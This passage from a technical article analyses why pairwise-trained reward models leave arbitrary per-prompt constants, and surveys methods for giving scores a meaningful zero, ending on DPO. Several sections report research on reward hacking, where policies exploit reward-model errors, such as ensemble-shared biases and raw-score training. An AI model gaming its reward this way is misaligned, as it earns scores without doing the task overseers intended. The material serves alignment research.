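where $r$ is the reward score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This is the Bradley-Terry model with responses as the items. Both responses answer the same prompt, so for any function $C(x)$ of the prompt,

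$$\big[r(x,y^+) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

Adding $C(x)$ therefore changes neither the loss nor any predicted preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the model underdetermined for this reason.

When teachers compare essays from one pool, chains of comparisons can link every essay to every other, which leaves one free constant for the whole pool. A typical preference dataset never compares responses to different prompts, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 free constants, one for each prompt.

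The table gives an example with two prompts. The shifted scores are the original scores minus 5 for both responses to the harmless prompt and plus 5 for both responses to the dangerous one.

| Response | Original score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, better answer | 3 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt, worse answer | 1 | −4 |
| Dangerous prompt, refusal | −1 | 4 |
| Dangerous prompt, compliance | −4 | 1 |

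Both sets of scores predict that judges prefer the better harmless answer 88% of the time and the refusal 95% of the time. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above zero. With the original scores, the filter keeps both harmless answers and discards both responses to the dangerous prompt. With the shifted scores, it discards both harmless answers and keeps the response that complies with the dangerous prompt.

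### Which uses are safe

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that even unlimited data may leave a set of reward functions that fit equally well, so that the reward is only partially identifiable. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a given use if every function in the set gives the same result. For same-prompt comparisons, the test is whether the result changes when a prompt-dependent term $C(x)$ is added to the reward.

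Picking the best of several responses to one prompt passes the test, since every candidate gets the same constant. So does the optimum of the usual reinforcement learning objective, when each prompt gets a single response. There, developers train a language model (the policy, $\pi$) to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the policy maximizes

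$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\exp(r(x,y')/\lambda)$$

The objective then equals $\lambda \log Z(x)$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The policy can't affect $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi = \pi^*$. Adding $C(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its denominator $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(C(x)/\lambda)$, which cancels. If the reference model gives the two harmless answers equal probability and $\lambda$ is 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of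 88% and 12%, whether their scores are 3 and 1 or −2 and −4. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, relies on the same cancellation.

Real training works from samples and stops short of the optimum, so the constants could still affect the course of training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn an offset for the prompt template and subtract it before optimizing the policy, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If this offset depends only on the prompt, subtracting it leaves the optimum unchanged, so any benefit must come from its effect on the course of training.

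| Use | Does the constant matter? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | No |
| Finding the KL-regularized optimum for single responses | No |
| Comparing two language models' average scores on the same prompts | No, because both averages include the same constants |
| Comparing average scores on different prompts | Yes |
| Keeping responses above a threshold | Yes |
| Ranking responses to different prompts | Yes |
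| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models | Yes, because each model has its own constants |
| Adding up scores over the turns of a conversation | Usually |

### Ensembles of reward models

A policy can earn high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to score each response with several reward models and combine the results cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest score. This can be unreliable even when all the responses answer the same prompt, because each reward model adds its own constant to its scores for that prompt.

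Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 4, and model 2 gives them −3 and −1. If we rank each response by the lower of its two scores, both scores come from model 2, and B ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores makes them 7 and 9, which doesn't change its preference for B. But the lower scores now both come from model 1, so A ranks higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the minimum and the median are "meaningless" if the constants differ between models. Another cautious rule, the mean score minus the standard deviation, has the same problem because the constants affect how far apart the models' scores are for each response. A plain average avoids this problem because the constants raise or lower it equally for every response.

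They add a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ during training, which pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. In the example, model 1's scores would become 0.5 and −0.5, and model 2's would become −1 and 1. The minimum would be −1 for A and −0.5 for B. B would win again, but this time because its 2-point lead under model 2 is larger than A's 1-point lead under model 1.

This aligns the reward models with each other, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The refusal and compliance in the earlier table would score 1.5 and −1.5, and the two harmless answers 1 and −1. A filter at zero would keep the preferred response in each pair, however good or bad the two responses were.

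Even with the constants fixed, reward models trained on the same comparisons can score new outputs differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning runs from each. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

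They call this underspecification, meaning that the reward models agree on data like their training data but disagree on other data. Prompt-dependent constants can't explain the disagreement, because they never affect which of 16 responses to one prompt scores highest. Comparisons of the new kinds of output could reduce underspecification, but same-prompt comparisons can never determine the constants.

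Ensembles of reward models help with underspecification. Each method picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared these picks with summaries from the starting model. Summaries picked by averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs won 90% of the comparisons, versus 87.3% for five from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Plain averaging usually did at least as well as more cautious ways of combining the scores.

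But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble.

### Conversations with several turns

Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the KL-regularized optimum, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. In a conversation, however, each reply affects what the user says next, and therefore the later contexts. If judges compare only replies to the same context, their comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each context, and the policy can influence which constants are included in its total reward.

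Suppose an assistant can either ask a clarifying question or guess what the user wants, and both moves score 0. The best next reply scores 3 after asking and 2 after guessing, so asking is better. Adding 2 to the score of every reply after a guess doesn't change any preference between replies in the same context. But guessing now leads to a total score of 4, compared with 3 for asking, so the best policy is to guess.

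In general, let $s_t$ be the context at turn $t$, $a_t$ the reply, and $\gamma$ a discount that gives later turns less weight. With the constants included, the policy maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t)$$

The policy cannot affect $C(s_0)$, which depends only on the opening prompt, but it does affect the later terms, so training also rewards it for steering conversations towards contexts with high constants.

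There is one kind of added reward that never changes the best policy. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every context, with zero at the end of the conversation, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each turn. Over the first two turns, the additions come to

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

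The middle potential cancels, and the same happens at every later turn. Over a whole conversation, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the policy can't influence.

The constants in the example don't have this form. Turning the extra 2 points after a guess into shaping would require subtracting $2\gamma$ from the score of the guess itself. Judges can compare asking and guessing directly, and this subtraction would change the preference between them. Shaping would keep this preference unchanged only if the constants after asking and after guessing were equal, and training on same-context pairs doesn't ensure that. Unequal constants don't always cause harm, since adding only 0.5 after a guess would still leave asking ahead, by 3 to 2.5.

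The same issue can arise within a single response, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token creates a new context. Scoring only the finished response avoids it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead derive a score for every token from a model trained to imitate good answers. They show that the model's log-probability for a token satisfies

$$\log \pi(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

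where $r$ is the reward that would explain the good answers and $V$ measures the value of continuing from a given context. The extra terms are potential-based shaping with $\Phi = V$ and $\gamma = 1$, so this token-level score has the same best policies as $r$.

For conversations, one solution is to ask judges for different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of whole sequences of behaviour from the starting point determine the reward up to potential-based shaping, except for events that can never occur. Their theorem allows comparisons between sequences with different starting points, but the result still holds if judges compare only conversations with the same opening prompt. The free constant then depends only on the opening prompt. If judges can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, their comparisons determine the reward for everything that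 can happen.

These theorems assume unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The judges' inconsistency is useful because the size of the reward gap between two sequences can be inferred from how often judges disagree about them. If judges always picked the same sequence, their choices would show only which one is better.

How much ambiguity in a reward function is tolerable also depends on where the policy will operate. Skalse and colleagues show this for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and 1 for Y have the same average as 11 for X and −9 for Y, so the expert acts identically under both. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, it is worth 1 under the first reward function and −9 under the second.

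### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. Adding a prompt-dependent term $C(x)$ to the rewards can't change the result, so high benchmark accuracy is no evidence that a threshold or a ranking across prompts will work.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, test selection across prompts by pooling responses to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest reward scores, and averaging their human ratings. In one experiment, they trained versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on human ratings. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the rating gaps between responses to the same prompt, while another learned only the gaps. The gaps-only version ordered same-prompt pairs slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses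 it selected from the pool had an average human rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

The opposite mistake is to pool scores across prompts when the task is to choose among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a language model that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Choosing its top-scored answer captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve over random choice.

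### Whether one network learns comparable scores

A real reward model is a single network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the argument so far has treated the constants as if each could be set separately. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest that sharing parameters may lead the network to adopt one scale. They speculate that a common scale could help it generalize, because training shows it many prompts with only a few responses to each, and that some responses, such as refusals, might get low scores whatever the prompt.

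Sharing parameters across prompts still leaves the constant added to each prompt's scores undetermined. If the network can compute a function $C(x)$ of the prompt and add it to its scores, the resulting reward model fits the same-prompt pairs just as well. Sharing can only make some constants more likely than others, and whether the likely ones are useful is an empirical question.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone predicts the average score of a language model's responses to it. They sampled responses from five language models, 32 for each of 4,000 prompts, and scored them with reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. A linear function of an off-the-shelf numerical summary of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variance in one reward model's average scores on new prompts. This would have been impossible if each prompt's scores were shifted by a separate arbitrary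 constant.

The result shows that the constants vary systematically, but not that they reflect quality. If a reward model added 5 to the score of every response to a cookery prompt, its scores would also be highly predictable. The paper's application, choosing which language model should answer a prompt, doesn't show that the constants reflect quality either, because it compares expected scores on the same prompt. The constant therefore cancels, even after subtracting each model's running cost.

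The *Poolwise* experiments do compare scores with quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had six released reward models, three of them trained on preference pairs, each select 30% of 1,512 rated responses from the HelpSteer dataset. The selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt, which removes $C(x)$. Using the adjusted scores lowered the average rating of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest drops were for models trained on pairs. The pair-trained models' score differences between prompts were therefore informative on the whole, although their training objective didn't require that.

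Some prompts get better answers than others, so subtracting each prompt's average also removes real differences in quality. The drop therefore shows only that the raw differences between prompts are better than none. Selecting responses by the human ratings themselves gave an average of 3.73, which gives a rough idea of how far those differences are from ideal. Of each reward model's shortfall from that average, 0.36 to 0.48 points came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others, and only 0.035 to 0.055 points came from misordering responses to the same prompt. The ideal is out of reach because it uses noisy individual ratings with hindsight, but the first kind of error is the one that better constants could correct.

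On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings showed almost no consistent differences between prompts, but such differences accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The two datasets used different responses, raters and rating procedures, so some of that increase may be correct. Even so, a developer using one of those five models who expected the threshold to keep about 30% of responses would keep far more.

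*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and compared each score with its rank among the responses to that prompt. The relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a score alone doesn't show how good a response is relative to the alternatives.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, *WildReward*, on a common scale, using users' reactions to single responses sorted into four levels from rejection to satisfaction. To test whether its scores were comparable across conversations, they took 948 responses from different conversations and measured how often a response that users liked scored higher than one they disliked. WildReward clearly beat reward models trained on pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same labelling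 procedure as its training data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the larger version of WildReward on HelpSteer, it selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, near the bottom of the range for the other six models.

Judges could also compare responses to different prompts, which would connect the separate scales. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that restricting comparisons to one prompt has no inherent advantage, and found that comparisons across prompts improved reward models. Enough of these comparisons would leave a single constant for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt.

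## Ways to give a reward score a meaningful zero

Same-prompt comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's reward scores, so a positive score doesn't mean that a response is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding a calibration layer that turns scores into probabilities before anyone uses them to decide whether a response is safe to release. But a layer that receives only the score can't remove a constant that varies from prompt to prompt, so it could still rate compliance with a dangerous request as safer than a good answer to a harmless one.

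Setting a meaningful zero requires information that comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't contain. That information can come from reference responses, an option to reject every response, comparisons across prompts, or absolute labels.

### Subtracting the score of a reference response

A developer can score a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt and subtract its score from the scores of the other responses. The constant $C(x)$ cancels, and a centered score of zero means "as good as the reference". This method requires no new human judgements.

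Subtraction alone doesn't affect the KL-regularized optimum, which ignores any constant shared by all responses to a prompt. The reference starts to matter when a curved function follows the subtraction. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train the policy on

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

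One approach aims for a policy that samples from the starting model's responses, with each response reweighted by the probability that it is good. A response counts as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference, which has probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ under the Bradley-Terry model. The KL-regularized optimum weights each response by $\exp(u/\lambda)$, so it matches this target when $\lambda = 1$ and $u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$.

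Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores would make the optimal policy depend on the free constant. Scores of 3 and 1 become −0.05 and −0.31, while the equally valid scores −2 and −4 become −2.13 and −4.02. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy picks the better one 57% of the time in the first case and 87% in the second. In an experiment on helpfulness, Wang and colleagues found that subtraction alone made no difference, the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse, and using both improved them.

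The log-sigmoid rises almost linearly well below the reference and is nearly flat well above it, so training concentrates on weak responses. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\lambda = 1$, the optimal policy raises the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01.

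The transformation can also change which response ranks higher when a developer adds up scores for several qualities. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. For both responses, the raw scores relative to the references add up to 4.39. The transformed scores add up to the logarithms of 0.81 and 0.45, so the first response scores higher. Adding the transformed scores treats the two judgements as independent given the prompt and response.

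Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), drop the logarithm and average over $M$ references. They call the result Preference As Reward:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

One way is to use the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat a reference response. The estimate runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the response would win half the time. One reference per prompt worked well, although the default was ten.

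The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting model, a fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, after one pass through the training prompts. The figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, with the references' 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
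| Preference As Reward | 70.8% |

The raw score led to severe reward hacking. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum uses no reference, yet it did nearly as well as Preference As Reward, so a meaningful zero can't explain most of the improvement. The zero does seem to matter for curved functions, since sigmoid-like functions of centered scores beat the same functions of raw scores. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the sigmoid, because the policy starts close to the reference, where the curve is steepest and learning is fastest. They acknowledge that their method barely improves the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

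A centered score is zero when a response scores the same as the reference, so a weak reference makes a positive score easy to get. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues usually set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. If the starting model nearly always answers a question wrongly, the response at that percentile is probably wrong too, and a slightly better wrong answer gets a positive score. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". A refusal is harmless whatever the question, but it would set a very low standard for helpfulness.

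A shared reference response also helps with ensembles. Subtracting each reward model's score for the reference from its other scores cancels the constants that made the minimum and median across models meaningless. The lowest centered score then shows how a response compares with the reference under the least favourable model.

### Letting annotators reject every response

Another approach is to change the question that annotators answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) lets annotators choose either one of the responses or an outside option, which means that none is acceptable. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs with no valid response, but its creators used it only to discard those pairs.

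Rho and Lee borrow a model from economics. Each option has a fixed value plus a random error, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax. Setting the outside option's score to zero gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(R_j)}, \qquad R_i = \log\frac{P(\text{choose } y_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

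The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the response over the outside option. If annotators choose response A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and neither 30% of the time, the scores are 0.69 and −1.10. Adding a constant to both would change the predicted share of "neither" choices, so the data now determine the zero. Annotators are as likely to choose a response with a score of zero as they are to choose the outside option.

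That reading depends on the errors being independent. Suppose annotators accept a borderline answer half the time when they see it alone, which gives it a score of zero. If they instead see two nearly identical copies, anyone who rejects one will reject the other, so the rejection rate stays at 50% and each copy gets 25% of the choices. The model then gives both a score of log(0.25/0.50), or −0.69. The score drops because the alternatives are alike, even though the answer is no worse. Rho and Lee call independence a tolerable approximation for their setting and say that similar alternatives would need a richer model.

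The proportions of outcomes in the data also determine the zero, so developers shouldn't rebalance them. Suppose annotators reject both responses in 10% of cases and choose each response in 45%. If a developer resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common, every score falls by 1.50. A response that annotators choose four times as often as the outside option should score 1.39, but now scores −0.12 and appears unacceptable.

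Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model (270 million parameters) that they had tuned to write positive movie reviews. They simulated an annotator's choices using a sentiment classifier that scored each text from −1 to 1. The outside option always scored 0, and they added Gumbel noise before each choice. These simulated choices satisfy the choice model's assumptions by construction, so the experiment can't show whether people's choices do. It also doesn't test thresholds that differ between prompts, because the outside option had the same value for every prompt.

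When the reward model picked the best of $N$ responses, the number of chosen responses that were unacceptable but scored above zero rose from 104 at $N = 1$ to 210 at $N = 32$, even though average quality improved. With more bad responses to choose from, the reward model is more likely to overrate one of them.

Rho and Lee instead generate responses in batches and stop once the best so far exceeds a threshold. To allow for the number of responses, they raise the threshold $\tau_N$ until

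$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score $s$ or less. The best of $N$ such responses then has the same chance of passing as a single response has of scoring above zero. If 90% of responses to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 responses is at the 99.7th percentile.

| Method, with up to 32 responses | Unacceptable winners accepted | False positive rate | Acceptable winners recognised |
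|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 54.1% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold at zero | 225 | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 15.8% | 65.7% |

The raised thresholds were 0.599 after 16 responses and 0.748 after 32. They cut false acceptances by 70% but also rejected about a third of the acceptable winners. A threshold at zero saved over 22% of the running time but did not reduce false acceptances, so a zero that is meaningful for one response is not a safe cut-off for the best of many responses.

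### Comparing answers to different questions

Comparisons across prompts can reduce the separate constants to one for the whole dataset. For 10,000 prompts, this takes at least 9,999 such comparisons, and considerably more when judges are inconsistent. The zero is still arbitrary, but if the developer knows that one response is just acceptable, subtracting its score from every score makes zero mean "just acceptable" for all prompts.

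Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. They argue that annotators should make fewer mistakes on them. They assume that an annotator picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the true quality gap and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. A model's responses to the same prompt are often similar, so the gap is small. With normally distributed quality, a variance of 1 within each prompt and $\beta = 1$, annotators get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If the prompts' average qualities also vary with a variance of 1, for a total variance of 2, annotators get 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs right. Sun and colleagues prove that the improvement holds for a broad class of distributions.

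More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful, because some easy comparisons may reflect only that one prompt gets better answers than another. Sun and colleagues' experiments address this concern by measuring how much quality improved when reward models, each trained on 40,000 comparisons, chose among responses to the same prompt. Cross-prompt training helped across six base models and two datasets. It helped most when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and made little difference when they were the best and worst.

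The annotators in these experiments were existing reward models with simulated errors. A reward model gives every response a number, so it can always compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof. But if it was trained on same-prompt pairs, the result depends partly on the arbitrary constant it adds to each prompt's scores. The experiments also tested only choices between responses to the same prompt, so they don't show that the resulting scores are comparable across prompts.

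People's comparisons between responses to different prompts may not have a clear meaning. Suppose one response correctly names the capital of France, and another gives mostly correct advice about a serious illness. An annotator who cares about accuracy prefers the first, while one who cares about benefit to the user may prefer the second. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed value on a common scale and that annotators differ only by random errors. If annotators use different criteria, the fitted gap between two prompts depends on how many people used each criterion. Instructions that specify the criterion would help. For example, "Which response could cause more harm?" is easier to apply across prompts than "Which response is better?" Researchers could also check whether people agree on cross-prompt pairs as often as on same-prompt pairs.

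### Safety flags and the sign of a cost

Absolute labels fix the zero directly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate helpfulness from harm and train a cost model for the latter. Annotators flag each response as safe or unsafe and also say which of two responses is more harmful. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response, the loss for one pair is

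$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $C$ is now the cost and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the gap, as in any Bradley-Terry model, while the other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. For two unsafe responses with costs of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.49. Subtracting 5 from both costs preserves the gap but raises the loss to 6.27.

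Dai and colleagues interpret each flag as a comparison with an imaginary response that has zero cost and lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. This interpretation assumes that annotators judge the border as consistently as they judge the gap between two real responses, because both judgements are measured in the same unit.

Training then maximizes helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. A penalty weight rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, which only works if the zero is meaningful. But the policy could meet an average limit of zero and still give some unsafe responses. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4. Dai and colleagues add an adjustable constant to the average to make the limit stricter.

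After three rounds of training, the share of test responses that human annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The rounds also added new attack prompts and annotations, so the drop can't be attributed to the zero alone. The sign of the cost model's score classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also adds safety labels to its harmlessness comparisons when training a cost model.

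*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons outweigh the flags. Six responses to a prompt have six flags but form 15 pairs, and the loss forces the cost model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. In one of the paper's examples, the cost model rated a safe response as unsafe. The paper is right that there are more distinct comparisons than flags, but the loss above repeats both flags in every pair, so 15 pairs contribute 30 flag terms. Two harmless responses can also have different costs, such as −1 and −3, that satisfy both the comparison and the flags. The paper proposes training a classifier on the flags alone. However, when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's logits as costs, training reduced harm much less than with their combined cost model. The comparisons therefore seem to provide useful information about how far a response is from the border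 set by the flags.

### Numeric ratings and ordinal scales

Training a reward model on ratings can fix more than one point on its scale. If annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 and the model learns to predict those ratings, adding 1 to every prediction makes the predictions wrong. The instructions to the annotators define what each number means.

Comparisons became popular because people find absolute scores hard to assign. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet may confidently pick the better of two responses. Raters also differ in strictness, and one rater's standards can drift over time. Suppose a lenient rater would give responses A and B ratings of 8 and 6, and a strict one would give them 5 and 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, B appears better,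 with a 6 to A's 5.

Each rater's strictness is a constant, so it cancels when the same person compares both responses, and the scale's zero cancels with it. A developer can try to keep the zero by modelling each rating as the response's quality plus the rater's offset, if the raters' assignments overlap. But adding 1 to every quality and subtracting 1 from every offset fits the ratings equally well, so the developer also needs a convention, such as requiring the offsets to average zero. The scale then reflects the average standard of those raters.

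Annotators who compare responses still disagree about which is better. In the study by Fu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 78% of 200 comparisons. In the study by Dai and colleagues, agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but 61.7% when annotators had to combine both into one preference. Asking about one quality at a time helps with both comparisons and ratings.

Coarse labels ask less of annotators than precise ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model rate a response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities of the nine digits, rescaled to sum to one. The probability that chosen response $c$ beats rejected response $r$ is

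$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

where $p_c(i)$ is the probability of rating $i$ for the chosen response. A scale with fixed ends still doesn't give the ratings a meaning. If the model is certain of both ratings, 9 against 7 and 3 against 1 both give a preference of 100%. The paper therefore adds labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which training ties to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Two bad responses can still differ within the lowest band. Only some of the pairs need labels, and the rest can be ordinary comparisons.

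On a benchmark with quality labels, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons alone and 5.2% with the added labels. The model trained only on comparisons already tended to rate expert-selected good responses above 5 and bad ones below 5. Training on comparisons alone can't produce this, so the language model probably already associated high digits with good quality. Adding the labels moved the ratings further towards the top and bottom bands. But the selected responses were clearly good or clearly bad, so this test provides little evidence about ratings near the borders between bands.

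The labels had mixed effects on ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The paper suggests the cause may be noise in the general-purpose labels, which were generated by an AI system and given simple manual corrections. On role-play data with more careful manual labels, the average score of a smaller model rose from 68.1% to 70.2%.

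### Two bad answers under each method

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia for cleaning. Answer A says yes, with a window open. Answer B says yes, and recommends closing the windows. Both are dangerous, because the mixture gives off toxic gas, but B is worse. A reward model trained on same-prompt pairs might score them 4 and 2, or equally well −1 and −3. The table uses invented numbers to show how each method could score the two answers.

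| Method | A | B | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from a poor starting model, score 3 | +1 | −1 | A is better than another bad answer |
| Correct reference answer, score 8 | −4 | −6 | Both are much worse than a correct answer |
| Outside option, chosen 90% of the time | −2.3 | −4.3 | Annotators usually reject both |
| Cross-prompt comparisons, centered on the average response | −1.5 | −3.5 | Both are worse than the average response |
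| Safety flags | +2 | +4 | Both are unsafe, since a positive cost means harm |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 2.4 | 1.3 | Both are in the "bad" band |

A filter that keeps answers better than the reference would release A in the first row and reject both answers in the second. The cross-prompt scores would also become positive if most other responses in the dataset were even worse. The outside option and the absolute labels don't depend on the quality of other responses, but they do depend on what the annotators know. If most annotators believe that an open window makes the mixture safe, A will get a favourable score under those methods too.

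## Training on margins and group averages

Ratings and safety flags can give a reward score a meaningful zero, but two of the most common ways to train language models don't use one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each sampled answer with the others in its group. Either method can improve on its own training objective while good responses become less likely.

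### How DPO reduces a reward to a margin

DPO starts from the KL-regularized optimum, in which the best policy $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same $\lambda \log Z(x)$. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how substituting the formula into that loss removes the term:

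$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

The policy acts as its own reward model, with implicit reward $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training increases the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.

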